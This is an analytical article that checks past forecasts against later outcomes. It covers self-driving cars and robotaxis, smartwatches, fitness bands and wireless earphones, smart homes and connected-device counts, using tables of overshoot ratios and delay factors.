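John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made one of the boldest forecasts in September 2016. He wrote in *The Third Transportation Revolution* that self-driving fleets would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to end in major American cities by 2025. Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, reported for the Associated Press that Zimmer expected this because robotaxi rides would be cheaper than owning a car. Carmakers were slightly more cautious. They expected most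 consumers to start buying autonomous vehicles by 2025, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*.

None of Zimmer's predictions came true. Lyft gave 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Even if every Waymo ride in the country today were a Lyft ride, driverless cars would provide only about 3 per cent of that. Lyft also promised in its presentation slides "one billion electric autonomous rides per year by 2025". Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, so even if Lyft gets credit for all of them, the promised figure was about 67 times too high. Most households in nearly every large American city still own a car. New York is an exception, but it already was one long before Zimmer wrote.

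The table sets his claim beside those of other companies. Delay factors marked "at least" belong to promises still unfulfilled in December 2026.

| Who | When made | What exactly | Due | Outcome | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
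| Toyota | October 2015 | Cars that drive themselves on motorways | About 2020 | On sale in April 2021, but the driver must supervise | About 1.1, if supervision is allowed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About December 2017 | Not reached | At least 5.5 |
| Ford | August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Never launched | At least 1.9 |
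| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | September 2021 | Nowhere near | At least 2.0 |
| Honda | June 2017 | Automated motorway driving | 2020 | March 2021, on 100 leased cars in Japan, in traffic jams only | About 1.1 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | A small paid service in San Francisco from 2022, since closed | At least 4.3 |
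| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None in 2020 | At least 4.5 |

Toyota and Honda came closest to meeting their dates because they promised the least. Both kept a person in the driver's seat and limited automated driving to the simplest kind of road. Honda missed its more ambitious aim of level 4 by about 2025, just as the other companies missed theirs. Ford, Honda and Toyota presented their dates as intentions, so the dates were closer to targets than forecasts.

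Google's forecast missed by three years, unless Brin meant "experience" to include rides with an employee at the wheel in case something went wrong. Volunteers in Phoenix were already taking such rides in Waymo's cars in April 2017, within the five years.

People in the industry disagreed about the dates. Pratt, who worked for a carmaker, warned against the optimism, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a much slower timetable at the start of 2018.

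### Elon Musk's next year

Musk has set more dates for self-driving cars than anyone else, and for most of a decade he has said full autonomy was a year or two away. In 2013 he expected Tesla to automate 90 per cent of miles driven within three years. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. From 2018 to 2025 he made a new forecast in most years, usually for the end of that year or the next. As with the headset rebound that IDC forecast, the predicted date kept moving back.

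Musk's coast-to-coast drive is the easiest of these to check, since it needed only one car. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025) traces the dates. In early 2016 Musk said that in about two years a Tesla would be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York. He later set a goal of demonstrating this by the end of 2017, and said he felt "pretty good about" it. He missed that date, and in February 2018 he told investors that Tesla could probably do the drive within three months, or "six months at the outside". Seven years later CleanTechnica was still asking what had become of it, so the delay factor is at least 14, even using the six-month estimate.

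Musk made a much larger promise about robotaxis in April 2019, when he said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". He acknowledged that regulators wouldn't approve them everywhere, but he didn't make the million depend on their approval. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars, according to Fortune (2025), and an employee in each front passenger seat. It began removing those employees from the cars in January 2026, so even the first driverless rides took four times as long to arrive as Musk had allowed.

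Some of Musk's short-range dates were accurate. Tesla released its motorway assistance system, which he had promised a year earlier, in October 2015, and opened the Austin service on the day he had tentatively named less than two weeks before. Both were release dates, which a company largely controls, whereas the dates he got wrong were for when an unsolved problem would be solved.

Two of Musk's predictions reach their deadlines this month. In April 2025 he predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. In January 2026 he expected fully autonomous Teslas to operate in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year, subject to approval, and in dozens of major cities. By late November Tesla ran cars without a supervisor in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida. Those two states hold about 16 per cent of Americans,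 so even a service covering every road in both would fall short of his lower figure.

### What held the cars back

A car that handles ordinary traffic can impress in a demonstration, but a driverless car must also handle rare situations. Musk explained this in May 2017, while predicting that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. He said a system that works 99.9 per cent of the time isn't good enough, because nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. At that rate, half a million trips a week would produce 500 crashes. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, or about one for every 20,000 rides, and the state counts any contact, however minor.

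Problems with rare situations, such as roadworks, can be hard to fix. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. It filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. Engineers had worked on the problem for months and thought they had fixed it, but on 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo says the cars near Burlingame caused no injuries or collisions.

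It also takes a long time to prove that a car is safe. Before removing the driver, a company usually assembles a safety case, an argument from test results that the remaining risk is acceptable. Americans drive more than 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a fleet has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before its deaths alone could show that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, Sherwood News reported. Companies therefore have to rely on simulation and on counts of less serious crashes.

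Some companies gave up. Uber was starting to carry passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh when Zimmer wrote his essay. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold the division in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. A year later in San Francisco, another car knocked a woman into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

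Permits and preparation slow down the companies that remain. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides in a few months, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Unlike a software company, which can release an app everywhere at once, a robotaxi operator has to get approval in each place and then supply it with cars, depots and staff.

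Investors are still paying for much of Waymo's growth. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, but those figures include other businesses, so they don't show Waymo's own loss. Tesla chose to rely on cameras partly because of the cost per vehicle, while Waymo also fits lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

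### Robotaxis in late 2026

Even so, driverless taxis are now in service, and their use is growing. When Waymo raised its $16 billion, it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, according to Fortune (2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities. Hong counts 15 by late October. In November the company said it was still giving more than half a million rides a week without using freeways.

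Most of the cars are still in a few places. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists at least 3,800 Waymos at the start of September, over two-thirds of them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Several newer cities had only dozens. The listed service areas add up to about 1,600 square miles, less than the area of Delaware.

Tesla's eight driverless areas cover about as much ground as Waymo's, but its cars drive far fewer miles. By October they had driven 3.3 million miles without a supervisor since the service began, while Waymo's drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September. Tesla may be catching up in the number of cars, since by 4 December it had registered 1,958 for driverless operation in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,297 a few weeks earlier. However, registration only permits a car to carry passengers, so some of these cars may not be in service.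 Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area isn't a robotaxi service, because every car still has a driver.

Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, not far behind Waymo at the time. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there.

Robotaxis still account for a tiny share of all trips. If each of the roughly 340 million Americans makes just two trips a day, they make nearly 5 billion a week, and Waymo provides about one in 10,000 of them. If "mainstream" means even 1 per cent of trips, Waymo's ridership would have to grow about a hundredfold.

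Miles driven overstate adoption. Hubbard (2026) analyses the unusually detailed figures that California publishes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In the third quarter Waymo's mileage in the state rose 18 per cent on the quarter before, but its rides fell 3 per cent, to 4.08 million. The cars had no rider on board for 47.9 per cent of their miles, up from 41.1 per cent. The data can't show why, but Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, or that the freeway pause left them badly spread out.

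### A million rides a week?

Waymo has made its own forecast, which is specific enough to check at the end of December 2026. Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, told the public to expect a million trips a week by then, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. The company's review of the year, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), was almost as firm, describing a million rides a week as a number "we're on a path to hit".

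Waymo's claim that it would reach a million rides a week by the end of December was reasonable when the company made it. Waymo had more than tripled its yearly rides in 2025. It was providing 400,000 rides a week in early February, so it needed to grow by about 9 per cent a month to reach a million, and it passed 500,000 soon afterwards.

Then growth slowed sharply. In California, Waymo's largest market, weekly rides reached 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged roughly 288,000 in July and August, according to Hubbard. They recovered to about 357,000 in September, when the company gave a record 1,528,823 rides in the state, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. That was only 8 per cent above April's level, whereas the planned pace would have brought growth of over 50 per cent in those five months.

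The national total is less certain, because it could have grown a good deal and still be described as "more than half a million". According to Herger's list, California had about 55 per cent of Waymo's cars. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the September total would have been around 650,000 rides a week. That estimate is probably too high, since new services take time to find riders. Waymo would therefore have to add at least 350,000 weekly rides by the end of the year, with its cars off the freeways. It will almost certainly miss its target, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

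The freeway pause explains part of the miss. The dip in rides closely matches the pause, and longer journeys are much slower on surface streets. A shortage of cars doesn't seem to have been the problem in California, because the miles Waymos drove there with no ride assigned rose 50 per cent in one quarter.

This is a small error for a forecast about self-driving cars. It is close to IDC's usual overshoot when forecasting headset shipments for a year already under way, and far smaller than Juniper's or Musk's errors. Waymo was extrapolating from a service that already had customers, whereas the forecasters of 2016 had to guess when such a service would exist.

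### Does a car with remote help drive itself?

People disagree about whether even Waymo has delivered a self-driving car, because workers in an office help its cars when they get stuck. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one for every 206 miles.

Waymo says in its defence that its staff advise the car but don't drive it. When a lane is blocked, for example, the car may send them a question with images from its cameras. A person answers or suggests a path, and the car's software selects and carries out the manoeuvre. SAE's definitions support this view. They count a person who steers or brakes from a distance (remote driving) as a driver, but not one who gives a driverless car information or advice (remote assistance).

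The amount of labour also favours Waymo. If each stop took ten minutes of somebody's time, which is probably too long, the quarter's stops would have kept an average of 12 people busy at any moment, for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. Waymo would need more staff to cover busy periods, but far fewer than one person per car.

Sceptics reply that a machine hasn't mastered driving if it regularly needs a human to interpret the road. A typical American motorist drives about 13,500 miles a year. At Waymo's rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, a car driven that far would need help 66 times, or more than once a week. The rate stayed the same from the second quarter to the third. The state's count may also understate how much the cars rely on people, if it leaves out questions that staff answer before a car has to stop.

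Relying on staff can cause the most trouble when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many of them first sent staff a request for confirmation, and some blocked streets while they waited for the overloaded staff to reply.

Both sides largely agree on how the system works, so whether the forecasts came true depends on what each one promised. Zimmer promised fleets that would carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo's cars do that, though for far fewer people than he expected. Business Insider defined a fully autonomous car as one that could handle every situation on the road. A Waymo that stops to get advice, or that the state has barred from its freeways, doesn't meet that standard.

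## Did forecasts for watches, fitness bands and earphones do better?

Forecasts for wearables were much more accurate than those for headsets or self-driving cars, and they were too low about as often as too high. The biggest errors were about wireless earphones, which several early forecasters barely considered and which now outsell every other kind of wearable.

### A research firm checks its own forecast

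IDTechEx's *Lessons From a Decade in Wearables* (2021) compares the market-research firm's 2016 wearables forecast with its data five years later. It calls such a comparison "relatively unusual" for a company in its business, because old forecasts rest on old assumptions and definitions. The article plots both sets of figures and explains the differences, but doesn't calculate how far off the forecast was for each product.

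IDTechEx forecast the number of smartwatches roughly correctly. It expected their prices to fall as fitness tracker prices had, but they stayed high, so revenue was higher than it had assumed. It also expected wearables to become independent of the phone much sooner than they did. The biggest miss by far was in earphones. The 2016 report had only basic data on headphones and hearing aids, and Apple launched its wireless AirPods at the end of that year. IDTechEx calls its VR and AR forecast fairly conservative but still lists it among the large misses.

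The firm admits it underestimated Apple above all, whose watch and earphones helped it take 36 per cent of all wearables revenue. It also underestimated how much a product depends on how advanced its components are. Earphone makers could draw on a huge industry that was already improving low-power radio, while AR still lacked good enough optics and displays.

IDTechEx judges its own forecasts rather leniently. It concludes that the "stories" behind its numbers remained correct and that errors for the separate products "tend to balance out". But this balancing doesn't help a client who invested in only one product. A firm with a much worse record might also never have published the comparison.

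### The Apple Watch's first year

Apple announced its watch in September 2014 and began selling it the following April. Shortly before the launch, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), in *How many Watches will Apple sell in 2015?*, surveyed analysts for Fortune, who on average forecast sales of 22.47 million for calendar year 2015. Apple didn't publish its sales figures, but IDC's *The Worldwide Wearables Market Leaps 126.9% in the Fourth Quarter* estimates the number at 11.6 million, which gives an overshoot ratio of 1.9.

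Individual forecasts varied widely. Above Avalon's *Establishing Apple Watch Sales Estimates* forecast 19 million, or 1.6 times actual sales. The research firm Strategy Analytics forecast 15.4 million (1.3 times), according to Cult of Mac, and the analyst Gene Munster forecast 8 million (0.7 times). AppleInsider reported that Munster also thought sales could reach 40 to 50 million by 2017, which was more than twice the actual figure if he meant yearly sales.

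Katy Huberty, an analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, made the most interesting error. She expected Apple to sell 30 million watches in the first twelve months. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Katy Huberty*, quotes her argument that analysts had underestimated Apple's first two mobile devices, and that the best guide to demand was the number of people who already used Apple products. More than 400 million people owned iPhones, so her forecast required about 7 per cent of them to buy a watch. Fewer than 3 per cent did in 2015. Her argument relied on the number of people who could use the watch, which doesn't measure how many would want one.

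Apple Watch sales then stalled in 2016. 9to5Mac's *Apple Watch adoption climbs 56% year over year to become global favorite* gives IDC's estimate of 17.7 million for 2017, up 55.9 per cent, which implies about 11.4 million in 2016. Above Avalon had forecast 33 million for 2016, nearly three times as many.

### Other watches and fitness bands

Early forecasts for smartwatches as a whole ranged from far too low to far too high. In 2013 Juniper Research expected makers to ship 36 million in 2018, according to Digital Commerce 360. In March 2014 Business Insider's *SMART WATCH FORECAST* put 2018 sales at 91.6 million. IDC later counted 75.3 million watches for 2018, so Juniper's forecast was about half the actual number and Business Insider's was about 20% too high. The research firm NextMarket forecast 373 million for 2020, according to The Fast Mode's *Smartwatch Market Forecast to Grow From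 15 Million in 2014*. That was at least 2.5 times the actual number, since the total was only 148.6 million even in the record year of 2022.

Gartner, another research firm, overestimated smartwatch numbers over much shorter periods. In February 2016 it forecast 50.4 million smartwatches for that year and 66.7 million for the next (Gartner, 2016). These forecasts were 1.4 and 1.6 times as high as its later figures of 34.8 million and 41.5 million (Gartner, 2017).

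IDC's forecast appears to have been the most accurate on total shipments, but it overestimated Apple's share. In December 2015 IDC forecast shipments of 88.3 million smartwatches for 2019, and makers shipped 92.4 million watches. Fortune reported that IDC expected 45.2 million of them to be Apple's, but Apple's share of the actual total works out at about 26 million. Other makers shipped about 66 million, not the 43 million IDC had expected. IDC's forecast also covered only watches that can run other companies' apps, so if the later count includes simpler watches, the totals match partly by luck.

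Some forecasters underestimated fitness bands. Canalys expected makers to ship 23 million wearable bands in 2015, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Wearable tech market to reach beyond wrists in 2014*. Fitbit and Xiaomi, the two biggest makers of fitness trackers, together shipped 33 million devices that year. Xiaomi's shipments rose from 1.1 million to 12.0 million, helped by a band that cost as little as $11.

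### How earphones changed the total

Many of the best-known forecasts covered all wearables together. Business Insider's *CHART* collects three early ones from IMS Research, ABI Research and its own research arm, BI Intelligence. The highest came from ABI Research's *Wearable Computing Devices, Like Apple’s iWatch, Will Exceed 485 Million Annual Shipments* (2013), which said wearables could become "the norm for most people within five years". The lowest forecast for 2017 came from Berg Insight's *Shipments of wearable technology devices will reach 64 million in 2017* (2013). The table also includes Juniper's forecast, from Datamation's *Wearables Market to Hit 116 Million Units by 2017* (2014), and IDC's first forecast, from CMO's *Wearables market to take off, hitting 112m devices in 2018* (2014).

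IDC's *Global Wearables Market Grows 7.7% in 4Q17* reports actual shipments of 104.6 million wearable devices in 2016 and 115.4 million in 2017. IDC's *Shipments of Wearable Devices Reach 118.9 Million Units in the Fourth Quarter* reports 178.0 million in 2018 and 336.5 million in 2019. Earphones made up 48.6 million of the 2018 total and 170.5 million of the 2019 total. The 2016 and 2017 totals probably include very few earphones.

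| Forecaster | When made | Year forecast | Forecast (millions) | Overshoot ratio | Ratio without earphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Research | September 2012 | 2016 | up to 171 | 1.6 | about the same |
| ABI Research | February 2013 | 2018 | 485 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| BI Intelligence | 2013 | 2018 | 300 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Berg Insight | October 2013 | 2017 | 64 | 0.55 | about the same |
| IDC | April 2014 | 2018 | 112 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
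| Juniper Research | September 2014 | 2017 | 116 | 1.0 | about the same |
| IDC | March 2015 | 2019 | 126.1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| IDC | September 2015 | 2019 | 173.4 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| IDC | December 2015 | 2019 | 214.6 | 0.64 | 1.3 |

The geometric mean of the nine ratios is 0.9, or 1.2 without earphones, compared with 10 for IDC's headset forecasts. So these forecasters were not strongly biased towards optimism, though individual forecasts could still be wrong by a factor of two or three. Across the three forecasts from 2015, IDC raised its figure by 70 per cent in nine months, whereas it kept postponing the boom it predicted for headsets.

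In March 2015, IDC's *Worldwide Wearables Market Forecast to Reach 45.7 Million Units Shipped in 2015* put 2019 earphone shipments at 0.6 million, about 280 times too low. It also forecast 101.4 million watches and bands, when 161.8 million were actually shipped. Its forecast for everything else, including clothing and eyewear, was almost six times too high.

Earphones are included in the total partly because IDC defines wearables loosely. It counts a pair if it is wireless, plays stereo sound and has at least one extra feature. Being able to call up a voice assistant with a tap is enough, even if the assistant runs on the phone. AirPods bought only for listening to music therefore count as wearables.

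Counting earphones makes ABI's forecast look more accurate than it was. ABI forecast sales of 485 million products such as activity trackers, watches, smart glasses and smart clothing, and its list didn't mention earphones. Shipments without earphones were only about 185 million in 2022. The total with earphones passed 485 million in 2021, three years late, reaching 533.4 million, according to IDC's *Holiday Quarter Woes Contribute to a Full-Year Decline in Shipments* (2023).

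### A good total made of bad parts

By late 2018 forecasters expected earphones to sell well. Gartner (2018) forecast shipments of 453.2 million wearables in 2022, with earphones as the largest category. The actual figures in the table below come from IDC. Those for earphones, wristbands and clothing are worked back from the growth rates in IDC's *Worldwide Wearables Market Is Forecast to Rebound in 2023 with Continued Growth* (2023). IDC's wearables total leaves out VR and AR headsets, so the table adds the 8.8 million that shipped in 2022.

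| Product | Forecast for 2022 (millions) | Actual (millions) | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones | 158.4 | about 307 | 0.52 |
| Smartwatches and sports watches | 142.9 | 148.6 | 0.96 |
| Wristbands | 51.7 | about 35 | 1.5 |
| VR and AR headsets | 80.2 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Smart clothing | 19.9 | under 2 | over 10 |
| Total | 453.2 | about 501 | 0.90 |

The total was only 10 per cent too low, which is excellent for a four-year forecast. But Gartner expected about 149 million too few earphones and 71 million too many headsets. Regardless of direction, the errors in the five rows add up to about 260 million devices, more than half of the market, but they nearly cancel in the total because some forecasts were too high and others too low. The two firms define their categories differently, so the ratios are approximate, but no plausible change in definitions would make the headset forecast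 accurate.

A forecast made a year later, for a much shorter period, also had errors that largely cancelled out. Gartner (2019) estimated in October 2019 that spending that year would be $7.9 billion on earphones and $7.2 billion on headsets. Gartner (2021) put the same year's spending at $14.6 billion and $2.8 billion, so the earlier total was only 12 per cent too low. Gartner may have changed what it counted between the two reports, but it seems to have missed nearly half of the earphone market even with most of the year gone.

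Gartner underestimated demand for earphones even though it knew why they would sell. In August 2017 it pointed out that phone makers were removing the headphone socket, and it forecast 206 million Bluetooth headsets for 2021. IDC's figures imply about 340 million earphones that year, even though IDC counts only those with extra features. The pandemic added to demand because people working from home bought better headphones for video calls.

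### How many people wear them now

IDC's *Worldwide Wearable Device Market, Q2 2026* puts wearable shipments at about 148 million for April to June 2026. Earphones made up 64.9 per cent of them, smartwatches 25.0 per cent and wristbands 7.4 per cent. Shipments of both watches and bands fell from a year earlier, and IDC expects the whole market to grow by 2.4 per cent a year until 2030.

Those figures allow only a rough estimate of how many people wear the devices. Omdia's *Xiaomi Reclaims Wearable Band Crown for the First Time Since 2020* counts just over 200 million watches and bands shipped in 2025. If makers shipped that many every year and every buyer wore one for three years, about 600 million people would be wearing one, or 7 per cent of the world's population. If a third of buyers gave up within a few months, it would be closer to 5 per cent. Either way, only a small minority of people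 worldwide wear one, though the share must be higher in rich countries.

The flat sales are harder to interpret. IDC expects smartwatch shipments to fall 3.7 per cent in 2026 and says people are waiting longer to replace their watches. Some may be happy with their old watches and others may have stopped wearing theirs, but shipments would look the same in both cases.

### What the successful products had in common

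A low price clearly helped Xiaomi's bands, but it can't be the main reason wearables sold. Smartwatches cost an average of about $222 in 2018, and makers still shipped tens of millions. VR viewers didn't last, even though phone makers gave many away.

It probably mattered more that wearables relied on a phone the buyer already owned. The phone supplied the internet connection and much of the computing power, so the wearable could be small and fairly simple. IDTechEx calls the smartphone "the single biggest enabler for wearables", and now expects devices to take decades, not years, to move away from it. But the VR viewers also relied on a phone, so relying on one wasn't enough either.

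The clearest difference is that the successful products did a job people already wanted done every day. Wireless earphones replaced wired ones, and people whose new phones had no headphone socket had a reason to buy them. Watches and bands tell the time, count steps and show messages. A VR viewer had no routine use. Smart clothing is a useful test of this explanation because everyone wears clothes daily. In March 2015 IDC expected it to be the fastest-growing category, but it hardly sold, perhaps because a cheap band could already do most of what the sensors in a shirt did.

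Such a pattern is easier to find afterwards than to turn into an accurate forecast beforehand. ABI noted in 2013 that a smartwatch adds functions to "an item most people already own", which was a good reason to expect watches to sell, but its forecast for all wearables was almost three times too high.

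## Did the smart home arrive when it was promised?

A smart home is one whose lights, heating, locks or appliances connect to a network, so that people can control them by phone or voice or let them run automatically. Watches and earphones sold one at a time, mostly as phone accessories, but smart-home enthusiasts expected many devices to work together. Most British homes now have at least one connected device, but far fewer have anything like the automated house in the forecasts. Whether the forecasts look accurate therefore depends on which kind of home is counted.

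### A score of 73 per cent

The most favourable review of smart-home predictions comes from Legal & General, a British insurer. In 2019 its researchers collected 150 predictions made since 1988 from more than 50 sources, including newspapers, computer magazines and a book by Bill Gates. They found that 73 per cent had become reality "in some form or another" (Rowe, 2019, *Study*).

The researchers sorted the predictions into "not possible", "not widespread" and "now widespread". A technology counts towards the 73 per cent if it exists, even if hardly anyone owns it. Mullins drew the same distinction with flying cars.

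The share of predictions fulfilled falls to 64 per cent if the technology must be in widespread use, according to nextpit's *70% of smart home predictions since 1988 are now possible*. That would be 96 of the 150 predictions, leaving only about 14 technologies that existed but were not widely used. But the 64 per cent may be a mistake, because both nextpit and Rowe also give that figure as the share of fulfilled predictions that came true on time, and nextpit seems to have confused two other figures from the same study. It reports that 49 per cent of people found robot vacuum cleaners less useful than expected, while The Ambient's *How do people feel about their smart devices?* gives 70 per cent for the vacuums and 49 per cent for people pleasantly surprised by smart thermostats. If nextpit made a similar mistake with the 64 per cent, the share in widespread use is unknown.

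The timing figure of 64 per cent leaves out the predictions that failed and covers just the 73 per cent that came true. Only 47 per cent of all the predictions came true on time, even if a technology merely had to exist for its prediction to count as true.

The forecasters predicted internet use better than home automation. Many of their successes, such as job recruitment sites, contactless payments, cloud storage and social networks, have little to do with houses. By 2019, every prediction about work had become possible, but only 40 per cent of those about wellbeing had. The most widespread category was utilities, which included online shopping, and the least widespread was cooking and chores.

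The successes weren't independent, since fast wireless internet made many of them possible. None of the 150 predictions anticipated the smartphone. In the early 1990s, several writers expected people to shop and follow interactive news through the television. Rowe counts these predictions as misses, but people now do both on their phones, so a more generous judge could credit the writers with predicting the activities, though not the device.

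### How many homes would be smart

Market-research firms made forecasts that are easier to check, though they disagreed on what makes a home smart. In July 2014 Strategy Analytics forecast that 27 per cent of British households and 38 per cent of American households would have at least one smart system by 2019, according to Netimperative's *1 in 9 UK homes to be ‘smart’ by end of year* (2014). The firm counted automated entertainment, energy, appliance, security and healthcare systems.

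The British forecast looks far too low, though part of the gap may come from differing definitions of a smart home. In May 2019 the insurer Policy Expert found a connected device in 76 per cent of households, according to Actuarial Post's *Smart Home Revolution* (2019). Swinton's *Smart Home Week Forum 2019* (2019) gives 57 per cent for the same month. Those figures imply overshoot ratios of 0.36 and 0.47. Swinton's figure includes smart TVs, but experts at the event it describes disagreed about whether to count them. Strategy Analytics probably had more than a streaming television in mind, because it expected the average smart household in Britain to spend £234 in 2014 alone.

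The consultancy Acquity Group predicted that 69 per cent of consumers would own a connected device in the home by 2019, as BetaNews' *Gartner makes the silliest claim yet regarding Internet of Things adoption* (2014) reported. That figure falls between the two outcomes if it is applied to Britain.

In the US, a narrower count can reverse the conclusion about whether a forecast came true. Around 2016, 19 per cent of US households with broadband owned a smart home device, according to Parks Associates' *Why Open Wins Over Proprietary In The Smart Home*. Strategy Analytics had put the share of all US households at 17 per cent in 2014, and its forecast implied nearly a quarter by 2016.

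The global forecasts were even further apart. Strategy Analytics expected 224 million smart homes worldwide in 2019, or one home in 8.5. A year later, Gartner's *Competition Is Increasing to Be the IoT Gateway to the Connected Home* (2015) forecast between 500 and 700 million by 2020, at least a quarter of the world's households. Gartner may have been about right if any home with a connected television counts as smart. But the paper was about gateways, the boxes that link a home's devices, and homes networked that way are much rarer.

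### Five hundred devices in one house

In September 2014, Gartner made a more famous claim that a typical family home in an affluent country could contain more than 500 smart devices by 2022 (*A Typical Family Home Could Contain More Than 500 Smart Devices*, 2014). BetaNews called this "one of Gartner's stupider predictions" the same day.

Gartner wrote "could", so its statement doesn't count as a forecast under Mullins's rules. But ITPro's *2020 vision* (2019) says Gartner predicted that the typical home "would have" 500 smart devices, and gives the wrong year for the claim.

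If it is scored as a forecast, it was at least eight times too high. *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the world had 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, not counting phones and computers, and that businesses accounted for 45 per cent of them. If the richest 200 million households owned all of the remaining 11.6 billion or so, they would average about 58 each, and the true average would be lower because there are more affluent households than that. Adding a dozen phones and computers per home would barely narrow the gap.

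Gartner based its number on what makers could cheaply connect. It expected the cost of connecting an object to fall towards $1, so that price would "seldom be an inhibitor". Katy Huberty made a similar mistake with the Apple Watch when she estimated demand from the number of people who could use one. But Gartner's analysts also warned in the same release that the number of smart objects in the average home would grow slowly for at least a decade, which is hard to reconcile with 500 of them in eight years.

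### Fifty billion connected things

The best-known forecast for connected devices was 50 billion by 2020. It covered factories, vehicles and phones as well as homes, so it could have come true without smart homes becoming common.

Hans Vestberg, then head of the network-equipment maker Ericsson, gave the number at a press conference in February 2010. Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) reported it as a prediction, but in Fortune's *Ericsson CEO* (2010), published the next month, Vestberg called it "our vision". Ericsson (2021) later insisted that it was "a vision, not a forecast" and complained that people quickly forgot this.

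The networking company Cisco has no such defence. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, a Cisco paper, plainly predicted 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. Evans started from 500 million devices in 2003 and cited a finding that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. At that rate, the number in 2010 would have been:

500 million × 2^(7/5.32) ≈ 1.2 billion

Evans instead gave 12.5 billion for 2010, ten times as many, and attributed that number to the growth of smartphones and tablets. The forecasts for 2015 and 2020 double it every five years, so they depend on a starting point that the stated method doesn't produce.

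Cisco later used a lower starting figure. It counted 8.7 billion devices in 2012, according to Tech Design Forum's *Internet of things (IoT)*, and still forecast 50 billion by 2020. That forecast assumed growth of 25 per cent a year, whereas the old rate, doubling every five years, was only about 15 per cent. At the old rate, the new count would have grown to about 26 billion by 2020.

That would have been much closer. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) puts the total at 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020. Of those, 11.7 billion were part of the internet of things (IoT), which here means connected objects other than phones and computers. The table compares the original forecast and several later ones with those counts. The 2016 forecasts come from IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016).

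| Forecaster | When made | Phones and computers included? | Forecast for 2020 (billions) | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, for Cisco | April 2011 | Yes | 50 | 2.3 |
| Ericsson | June 2015 | Yes | 26 | 1.2 |
| Evans, after leaving Cisco | 2016 | Yes | 30 | 1.4 |
| IHS Markit | 2016 | Yes | 30.7 | 1.4 |
| Gartner | 2016 | No | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| IDC | 2016 | No | 28.1 | 2.4 |

IDC's forecast looked only four years ahead but was about as far off as Evans's, which looked almost ten years ahead. IBM was much further off than either. In 2012 it forecast a trillion connected devices by 2015, more than 50 times the actual number.

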